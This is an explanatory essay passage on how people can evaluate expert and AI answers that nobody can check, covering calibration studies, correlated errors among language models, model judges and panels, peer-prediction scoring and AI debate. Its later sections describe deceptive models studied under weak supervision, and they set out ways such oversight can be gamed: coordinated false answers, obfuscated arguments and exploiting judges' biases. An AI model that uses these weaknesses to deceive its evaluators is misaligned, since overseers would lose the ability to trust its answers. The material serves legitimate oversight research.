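Finally, the evaluator can test two forecasters against each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), prove that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, in a fixed time and without any prior knowledge of the true probabilities. The test essentially compares the probabilities that the two gave to what happened. If ten events all occurred, and one forecaster had given each 80% while the other had given each 50%, the first gave the whole sequence about 110 times the probability that the second did. But as Pomatto points out, the method assumes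 that at least one of them is informed. If neither is, one will still do better than the other.

These theorems are about tests on questions whose answers are eventually revealed. Even if no ignorant person can pass such a test, passing it doesn't show that someone also knows the answers that are never revealed.

### What models can tell about their own answers

Researchers have asked whether a language model's confidence could help evaluators judge its answers to unchecked questions. If a model were more confident when it was right, and this held for all kinds of questions, an evaluator could use its confidence in place of a track record.

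In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported encouraging results in *Language models (mostly) know what they know*. They found that larger models were well calibrated on a range of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open-ended questions, they had a model propose an answer and then measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true, which they called P(True). They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there.

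Smaller models tested more recently have done much worse. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, measured P(True) in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of questions in six languages. They grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The typical gap was 27 to 37 percentage points, depending on the question set.

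The models were least accurate on one of the three sets, a collection of trivia questions, yet their confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones there. So an evaluator could not have judged how far to rely on a model's confidence on a subject from its accuracy on that subject. Yeom and colleagues also found that when they kept each answer the same and changed only the language in which they asked the model to assess it, the calibration error changed by up to 4 percentage points.

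Another way to study a model's confidence is to see whether the model acts on it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* describes a game in which a model answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the team's correct answers. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should pass them to the teammate. The experimenters tested 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

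On difficult multiple-choice science questions, eight of the 11 models did better than chance at deciding when to pass, but only two did on short-answer factual questions. When the experimenters swapped the formats, several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given a list of options, and the science questions became much harder to judge without one. Part of the problem was that some models passed too often or too seldom, whatever they knew.

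The models did better on a measure that allows for this, but still not very well. The correlation between whether a model chose to answer a question and whether it had answered it correctly in an earlier test was at most 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. If a model got half the questions right in the earlier test and chooses to answer half of them, a correlation of 0.32 means it makes the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this success may come from surface features such as the length of the question.

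These experiments suggest that a model's confidence is some evidence of whether it is right, though how much varies with the task, the format and the language. The tenant's question differs from most test questions in all three. But none of the experiments isolates the effect of difficulty, and the models tested are smaller or older than the strongest ones in use in late 2026, which may be better at judging whether they are right.

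### Can a reader tell a fact from a fabrication?

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, claim that no amount of progress will solve the problem as long as evaluators see only a model's text. The first of their two theorems concerns a question such as what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion in a possible world where the study exists, and decline to answer in one where it doesn't.

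Mason and Anand assume that the model's response depends only on the question, so it must respond the same way in both worlds. To count as honest, it has to give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world and decline with probability at least 1 − ε in the second. If ε is less than a half, these two probabilities sum to more than 1, which is impossible.

The proof is valid but less worrying than it sounds. An encyclopedia cannot be accurate in two worlds that differ, but its readers need it to be accurate only in their own. Models learn from text that people wrote in the actual world. If Dr Yamamoto's study exists, a model may have been trained on text about it, and developers in a world without the study would have trained a different model. The theorem does establish that a fixed model cannot adapt to facts that have left no trace in its training or in the question.

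In the second theorem, the model can look things up, but the supervisor who rewards it has limited resources for checking answers. Some fabrications take more resources to check than the supervisor has. The supervisor sees the same text whether such an answer is true or invented, and so gives the same reward. Training therefore cannot teach the model to give the answer when it is true and decline when it is not. Mason and Anand add that a chain of supervisors is no better if each sees only what the previous one passes on.

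This argument applies to any evaluator who cannot check, but it leaves out what a model might learn from other questions. A supervisor who rewards honesty on a thousand questions that are easy to check may produce a model that is also honest on those that are hard to check, or one that is honest only where someone could catch it lying. The proof covers only the rewards for the answer that nobody can check, so it does not show which will happen. Mason and Anand verified their formal results by computer, and they acknowledge that the real issue is whether their definitions fit actual systems.

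They also ran an experiment with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and 200 questions. Half the questions had known answers, and half were unanswerable, for instance because they were about people who do not exist. Taken at face value, the models' stated confidence was worse than chance at telling good answers from fabrications. Given one of each, the good answer had the higher stated confidence only 28% to 36% of the time, depending on the model.

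Mason and Anand got a better figure, about 76%, using entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words. They then supposed that someone could check only 30% of the answers and replace any fabrications with an admission of ignorance. Without any checks, the models responded correctly 75.8% of the time. Checking the longest answers raised this to 87.6%, and choosing answers by entropy instead raised it to 90.2%.

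In the experiment, the text of an answer did give an evaluator some information about whether it was correct. Length is visible to anyone, and checking long answers worked almost as well as using entropy. Even the stated confidence was informative, since an evaluator who preferred the *less* confident answer would have been right 64% to 72% of the time. Mason and Anand could correctly reply that developers might train these clues away. But entropy can also mislead. When models cited sources, their entropy was lower for invented citations than for real ones, the reverse of the pattern the method relies on. An evaluator who had validated the method on general knowledge would have been misled about citations.

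### When the answer key is wrong

All these figures rely on an answer key, the answers that the testers treat as correct. If the key contains mistakes, a speaker can lose marks for a right answer. Yeom and colleagues had human reviewers examine part of their material and found major defects in 38 of 144 translated multiple-choice items. In 23 of these, the answer options no longer matched the originals. Some errors that seemed to show a model's ignorance in another language may therefore have been caused by bad translation.

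They found a larger problem with the AI model they had used to mark the answers. It accepted 66% of a sample of multiple-choice responses, while the human reviewers accepted 38%. When they instead compared the full set directly with the answer key, the measured gap in accuracy between English and Hindi questions grew from about 4 percentage points to about 20. A tenant who relied on the AI model's marks would have thought that the language of his question made little difference to the accuracy of the answer.

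Widely used tests have had similar faults. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Few people can solve such problems, so few can notice a mistake in the answer key. The key is therefore likely to be least reliable on hard questions, where a track record would be most useful.

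In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software and automated checks determine whether the repairs work. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that the checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorised the expected repair can pass a faulty check that rejects another model's correct repair, so it can score higher than a model that understands the software better.

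### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could test whether success on checkable questions carries over by using questions that are possible but very expensive to check. They would first record the answers of many speakers, human and artificial, to both these questions and ones that are cheap to check, then pay specialists to check a random sample of the expensive ones. If speakers with better records on the cheap questions also did better on the expensive ones, and by a predictable amount, evaluators could use records on cheap questions with a suitable discount, but not if the relationship varied widely between subjects or speakers.

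The speakers should not know beforehand which answers the specialists will check. Otherwise they could save their effort for those questions, and developers could train a model on them. The specialists should also work without seeing the speakers' answers, since they might accept a wrong answer because it is fluent. Having two groups of specialists work separately would help to estimate how often the answer key is wrong.

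An evaluator with enough money could sample the questions that are expensive to check instead of the cheap ones. Suppose lawyers who read Japanese spent several days on each of 100 randomly chosen questions about Japanese leases and found that the chatbot had answered 90 correctly. Its accuracy on all such questions would probably be between about 82% and 95%. The tenant could apply this estimate to his own question if it came from the same pool, even though nobody had checked his answer.

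Random sampling cannot include questions that nobody will ever be able to check. For these, a speaker's track record is good evidence only if the evaluator has independent reason to believe that the speaker uses the same method as on the checked questions, as astronomers do for distant eclipses. Without such a reason, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as whether independent speakers agree.

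## Whether agreement can stand in for an answer key

An evaluator who cannot check an answer and has no relevant track record to go on can still ask someone else. The patient can see another dermatologist, and the tenant can paste his lease into a different chatbot. A matching answer will make either of them more confident, but how much more confident they should be depends on why the answers match.

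### Gurus, rumours and second opinions

Goldman gives two examples in which counting the people who agree is misleading. In one, a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they agree with him about everything, but they add nothing to what he has said. A novice who hears the same view from the guru and fifty followers has really heard one opinion. In the other, someone hears a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically, and the fourth telling makes it no more credible than the first.

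Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. Let H be a hypothesis that two speakers, X and Y, both assert. The strength of their joint evidence is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable their assertions are if H is true and if it is false:

P(X and Y say H | H) / P(X and Y say H | not-H) = [P(X says H | H) / P(X says H | not-H)] × [P(Y says H | X says H, and H) / P(Y says H | X says H, and not-H)]

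Suppose half of all moles like the patient's are malignant, and dermatologist X is right 80% of the time about both malignant and benign ones. X is then four times as likely to say "malignant" about a malignant mole as about a benign one, so when she says it, the patient should be 80% confident that the mole is malignant. If dermatologist Y always repeats what X says, Y's agreement adds no evidence, and the patient's confidence should stay at 80%. It should also stay there if Y repeats X only 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. But if Y reads the slide herself, is also right 80% of the time independently of X, and says "malignant", her agreement multiplies the odds by four, to 16 to 1, and the patient should be 94% confident.

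Y's opinion can add something even if she has talked to X, as long as she would sometimes have caught X's mistake. She might, for example, listen to X's reasons, look for defeaters that X overlooked, and find none. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent thinkers can outweigh a larger group that follows its leaders. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he says, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs would not have to side with the creationists.

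David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, defends a qualified version of the view that we should side with the larger number of experts. (He is not the C. A. J. Coady who argued that testimony must be largely true.) He argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing.

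Followers can count as evidence even if they only copy, because people choose whom to follow. Suppose the patient thinks X is equally likely to read slides perfectly or to toss a coin. Her verdict of "malignant" then makes the patient 75% confident. Suppose also that 60% of dermatologists who read slides perfectly have a junior colleague who repeats everything they say, but only 20% of coin-tossers do. Learning that X has such a colleague should raise the patient's confidence to 87.5%, although the colleague never looked at the slide. Goldman's formula allows for this, because X is more likely to have a follower when she is right.

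The gain soon runs out, however. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence because of what others have already said. Suppose dermatologists give their verdicts in turn, and each reads the slide correctly 80% of the time and hears every earlier verdict. If the first two go by their own readings and say "malignant", a third whose reading suggests "benign" should still say "malignant", since two readings outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred unanimous verdicts could therefore rest on two readings and justify 94% confidence rather than near certainty.

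### What a majority adds

Three independent sources that are each right 80% of the time will all be right on 51.2% of yes-or-no questions, and exactly two will be right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two of the sources copy the first, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The difference is larger when all three agree. The patient hears the same three verdicts either way, but they are right 98.5% of the time if the sources are independent and only 80% of the time if two are copies.

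The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 generalises the favourable case in this calculation. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, it falls towards zero. For example, when three independent sources are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

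Most real speakers are neither independent nor copies of one another. Statisticians describe the cases in between with the correlation of the speakers' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the speakers always err together. A group of n speakers then carries about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between speakers, ρ, is 0.2, ten speakers count as about 3.6 independent ones. Adding more speakers can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 5.

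A novice who doesn't know how a group of experts formed their opinions might assume that the opinions are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested something like this to Goldman, on the principle that people may treat unknown factors as irrelevant until they have evidence to the contrary. For language models, researchers now have a lot of evidence that the opinions are not independent.

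### Language models share their mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one time in three by chance. In a larger set of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

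A test of 15 models on Colombian law suggests that agreement is no more reliable on legal questions like the tenant's. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a user counting votes would often have rejected it.

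Developers often use models to judge other models' answers, and some use panels in the hope that the judges' errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

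Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed about such sentences, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the same pattern appears on other tests and with stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels of models which of two responses was better. The table gives their results for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges.

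| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Eleven models, strong and weak | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A majority vote of three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would have been right 98% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were built by rival companies, but voting raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point because they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The mixed panel had the most independent information, but its majority was less accurate because five of its members were much weaker. An evaluator therefore needs speakers who are both independent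 and accurate.

Hossain and colleagues did not establish why strong models err together. Adjusting for how hard each question was for the weaker models barely changed the result on RewardBench. Shared training text is an obvious possible cause, but a faulty answer key would also make all the best models appear to share errors.

Agreement still has some value. Kohli's judges were right far more often when they were unanimous than they were overall. A single model often beat the panel, but someone without an answer key doesn't know which model that is, so a vote may still be better than picking a model at random.

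### When one model checks another

Suppose a tenant asks a second chatbot to check the first one's answers, and each is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the second will disagree with 90% of the first one's wrong answers, and the answers on which they agree will be right 98.8% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second will catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, and the answers on which they agree will be right 93.4% of the time, not much better than the 90% from one chatbot alone.

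Kim and colleagues showed how shared errors distort the marks that one model gives another. They used a model's own answers as the key, so it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, and marked a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. As a result, weaker models looked better than they were and stronger models looked worse, so an evaluator using such a judge would underestimate a model stronger than the judge.

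Judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But when Goel and colleagues used a key to mark multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes were growing more alike as the models became more capable.

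### Scoring people when nobody has the answer

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the peer-prediction method, in which each person reports what they observed and the system uses this to forecast someone else's report. If one dermatologist says "malignant", for example, the system might calculate an 80% chance that another will say so too. It then pays the first dermatologist according to how accurate that forecast turns out to be. Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. But whoever runs the system has to know in advance how one person's observations are related to another's.

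Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed this requirement by asking people two questions: what their own answer is, and what share of the others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k scores:

ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p_j is this person's prediction for answer j. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The sum over answers rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when they are exactly right. Prelec showed that honest answers maximise a person's expected score even if they believe they are in a minority.

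*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) turned this idea into a rule, which is to pick the answer that is more popular than people predict. The paper's best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is the large city they have heard of. In a group of MIT students described in the blog post *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019), a third said no, and on average the students predicted that 23% would. The last column of the table treats that average as the geometric mean in Prelec's formula.

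| Answer | Share who gave it | Average prediction | ln(x_k / y_k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 77% | −0.14 |
| No | 33% | 23% | +0.36 |

"No" loses the vote two to one, but people gave that answer more often than predicted, so the rule picks it.

To see why this works, suppose everyone knows that 33% of people will say no if Philadelphia is not the capital, and only 10% will if it is. People differ only in how likely they think each case is. Anyone who is not certain will predict a figure between 10% and 33%, so the average prediction must be below 33%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, "no" will therefore be more common than predicted. The argument works however small the knowledgeable minority is, as long as more people say no when that is the right answer than when it is wrong.

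Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on questions that included state capitals, auction prices for art and diagnoses by dermatologists. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The rule needs answers from many people, so a hospital could use it but a patient with two dermatologists could not.

The argument assumes that many people answer, that they do so honestly and independently, and that they share the same background picture of how answers depend on the truth. It can fail if the people who know the answer don't realise how few others do. Suppose the third of students who said "no" had expected 90% of students to say it, and the rest had expected 20%. The average prediction for "no" would have been 43%, more than the third who actually said it, so the rule would have picked "yes". The curse of knowledge that psychologists observed in young children would have this effect in adults.

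Speakers can also coordinate. If all the dermatologists in a survey agree to say "benign" about every mole and to predict that everyone will say so, each scores zero. Prelec's scores always sum to zero across the group, so honest dermatologists would score no higher in total. The scoring discourages one person from lying when the others are honest, but it gives a group no reason to prefer honest answers to a prearranged one.

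### Small models scoring larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which can be much smaller, acts as a predictor. To score model S, the method works as follows:

1. The predictor estimates the probability of another model's answer without any help.
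2. It then reads S's answer and estimates the same probability again.
3. S's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
4. The method repeats this for the other models and adds up the results.

S gains about 0.69 if its answer raises the predictor's estimate from 20% to 40%, and loses the same amount if its answer lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%. Qiu and colleagues reason that someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who doesn't understand it cannot predict a well-informed answer.

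Their first experiment tested whether such scores could repair a dishonest model. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The predictor had only 135 million parameters, but the model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when a judge with 7 billion parameters graded the answers directly.

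Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish an honest model from a copy they had told to deceive. Judges that marked answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction tended to work better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the model was more than 100 times the size of the predictor. Their explanation is that a strong predictor can work out most answers alone, whereas a weak one has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

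The trend is uneven in the detailed results. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive version on 78.5% of questions. That fell to 44.3%, worse than chance, with a 3-billion-parameter predictor, and rose to 74.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The results also depended on the number of deceivers. When at least two of the four models were deceptive, one of the larger predictors rewarded the deceivers, though a smaller predictor mostly did not.

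These experiments are better evidence about honesty than about knowledge, because the honest and deceptive versions of a model had the same knowledge and differed in whether their answers reflected it. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with whether individual answers were correct, the correlation was 0.19 for the best predictor and −0.16 for the largest. They note that such correlations tend to be low when one of the two quantities can only be right or wrong. Averaged by subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A misconception that many models share would make their answers easy to predict from one another, so the method could reward it.

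Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium yields a higher score. But the proof assumes that a speaker's only information is their own answer. Suppose that half of all moles are malignant and that two dermatologists are each right 80% of the time, independently. If they report honestly, each scores about 0.07 per mole on average. If they instead ignore the moles and say "malignant" whenever the patient's surname begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, as half of surnames do, a predictor that has learned their pattern can forecast one's answer perfectly from the other's. Each then scores 0.69 per mole, about ten times as much.

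### Paying judges to judge one another

Qiu and colleagues score the models that answer, whereas Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, score the judges. One model writes an answer, several others judge whether it is correct, and the writer receives the majority verdict as feedback. An earlier method rewarded a writer and a single judge for agreeing with each other, which they could do by settling on a wrong answer.

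Chen and colleagues divide the questions into two sets. For each set, they count how often two judges both say "correct" (a), how often only the first does (b), how often only the second does (c), and how often neither does (d). They calculate ad − bc for each set and multiply the two results to get the payment. If a, b, c and d are 8, 2, 2 and 8 in each set of 20 answers, each set gives 60, and the payment is 3,600. If the first judge says "correct" every time, c and d are zero, so the payment is zero. The judges therefore earn nothing from the simplest empty agreement, which is to call every answer correct.

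Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a judge cannot expect to do better than it would by reporting its real opinion, whatever the other judges do. But it can do equally well by reversing every verdict, because this changes the sign of both results and leaves their product the same. They therefore keep each judge close to its starting behaviour, which must already be roughly truthful.

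They report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods on standard question sets, and say that models with 7 billion parameters could match or beat one with 65 billion. If that holds up, models can get useful feedback from one another without an answer key. But "truthful" here means that a judge says what it thinks. If most judges sincerely share a misconception, the majority verdict will be wrong, and the writer will learn to repeat the misconception.

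### What contradictions reveal

An evaluator with only one speaker can check whether that speaker's answers agree with each other. The tenant could ask his chatbot whether the landlord may keep the deposit and then, in a new conversation, whether the landlord must return it. If it says yes to both, he knows, without reading any Japanese, that at least one answer is wrong.

Contradictions can also set a lower limit on the amount of error. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions in two forms each and contradicts itself on 20. At least 20 of its 200 answers must be wrong, so its accuracy is at most 90%. The same method works for probabilities. If the chatbot gives a 70% chance that the landlord may keep the deposit and a 50% chance that he may not, the two should add up to 100% but come to 120%.

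The test sets no lower limit on accuracy. A chatbot that never contradicts itself could be wrong every time, for example if it always misreads the same word in the lease. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at 46 difficult science questions and found six that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model made the same mistake, both usually repeated it with high consistency. The sample is too small to show how common this is. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between a consistency score and correctness never exceeded about 0.15.

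A consistency test is therefore most useful for rejecting answers, though training could make it less useful even for that. If developers reward a model for not contradicting itself, it can become more consistent either by correcting its wrong answers or by changing its right answers to match the wrong ones.

### How much of a key is still needed

Researchers who use agreement in place of an answer key still need a key for some questions. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing a predictor by testing candidates on questions with known answers, which is wise given how much their results varied. Without such answers, nobody can tell whether a panel agrees because its members know the answer or because they learned the same myth.

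It is still unclear whether a small answer key can show how far to trust agreement on questions that cannot yet be checked. Researchers could test this on open questions that are likely to be settled within a few years. They would estimate how often the models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers, and use that to forecast how often unanimous answers to the open questions will prove right. If they forecast 93% and about 93% prove right across many fields, agreement can extend a key to new questions. If only 70% prove right, the models share more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones. The open questions should include some on which popular opinion is likely to be wrong, because voting and peer prediction are most likely to fail on those.

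Researchers could also test which differences between speakers make their errors more independent. Using models from different companies seems to help little. Giving the models different evidence might help more, for instance if one reads the lease while another works only from court decisions about similar clauses. People may also make different mistakes from models. If a lawyer who reads Japanese is right 90% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, her agreement would raise the tenant's confidence from 90% to 98.8%.

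## Whether arguments help a judge who cannot check the answer

The tenant cannot tell whether a lawyer or a chatbot has read his lease correctly, but he can ask both for their reasons and ask each to respond to the other's. He may be able to check part of an argument, or learn from the exchange which of them knows more. He may also believe a wrong answer because the argument for it sounded good.

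### Following the argument or judging the arguer

Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect argumentative justification. A hearer has direct justification if she is justified in believing an argument's premises and in thinking that they support its conclusion. If she cannot assess the premises, she can still have indirect justification by inferring, from how two experts argue, that one of them knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

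Suppose the chatbot says that the landlord may keep the payment because the lease calls it *reikin*, a gift to the landlord. The lawyer replies that the clause says *shikikin*, a refundable deposit. The tenant can check this part of her argument directly by comparing the characters in the clause with those in a dictionary. If she adds that courts read such clauses narrowly, he can only see whether the chatbot has an answer.

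Goldman calls this sign of greater knowledge "dialectical superiority". An expert has it when she answers the other expert's points but the other does not answer hers. Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, since coaching can produce them too.

### How debate is meant to favour the truth

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It usually works like this:

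1. The judge faces a question with two possible answers and cannot tell which is right.
2. Two copies of the same model each defend one of the answers.
3. Over a fixed number of rounds, each copy argues for its answer and replies to the other.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.
5. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the winner.

A judge cannot use Goldman's inference from performance to expertise when the debaters are two copies of the same model, because both have the same knowledge. If one side regularly does better, the reason must be the answer it has to defend. Debate therefore helps the judge only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

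Irving and colleagues expected this because they thought lying convincingly was harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a chatbot defends a false answer in 20 steps, one of which is wrong, and the tenant has time to check only one. If he picks a step at random, he has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. If an opponent that knows where the mistake is points to it, he needs to check only that step.

A debater with the false answer might make its argument so long and tangled that even an honest opponent could not find the mistake. Theorists call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater could also exploit errors that judges regularly make, such as trusting claims that fit what they already believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes theoretical work on both problems, including the suggestion that a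 varied jury would be harder to exploit than one judge.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In most experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

Early experiments with debate often gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges were more accurate after these debates than after consultancies, in which the consultant often obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges, while stronger consultants made judges less accurate. But a debater with a hidden text can win by quoting the decisive passage. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) let weak AI judges see everything the debaters saw, the judges were not consistently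 more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

### People and AI models judge the same kinds of debate

Carro and colleagues tested people and AI models on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and neither had access to a hidden text. The researchers recruited 507 people and balanced the groups so that about half of each began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

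Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before reading the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Among those who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but it partly reflects the low starting point. If everyone had guessed again at random after the debate, accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The final score of 53 out of 92 is also not clearly better than chance.

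Results from other groups make it more likely that the benefit is real. Among people who read a debate before discussing it with others, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Across these people and those who judged alone, 61.3% were right after the debate. Those who were at least 75% confident were right 74.0% of the time, so confidence was a somewhat useful guide to accuracy. When the researchers combined individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, and discussing the debate brought no further improvement.

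The AI judges had much less to gain. The table shows their results when the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma 3 4B are statistically significant. An obvious reason the models' results differ from people's is that most of the models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could correct few mistakes but could overturn many right answers.

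To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold the false general belief. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But a model that ignores a good argument may be following its instructions. People who are wrong about supersonic aircraft are under no such instruction, so the experiment cannot show that models are worse than people at weighing arguments.

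The same doubt applies to a result that seems to count against Irving and colleagues. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that false views may be more persuasive, or that judges may stick more firmly to a false belief they have been instructed to hold. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

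### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at how a judge uses an argument. In their version of debate, a model proposes its own solution to a problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees. Neither has to defend an assigned answer. A weaker model then labels the solution right or wrong, and developers could use these labels as rewards in training. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A computer can check the answers to both, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong.

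They compared this with a version of consultancy in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although for one of these a simpler prompt cut the gain to 7 points. It made no measurable difference for the other two pairs. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions.

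In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, the critic might give an input that made a program produce the wrong output, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony, and checked much less than it did without a critic.

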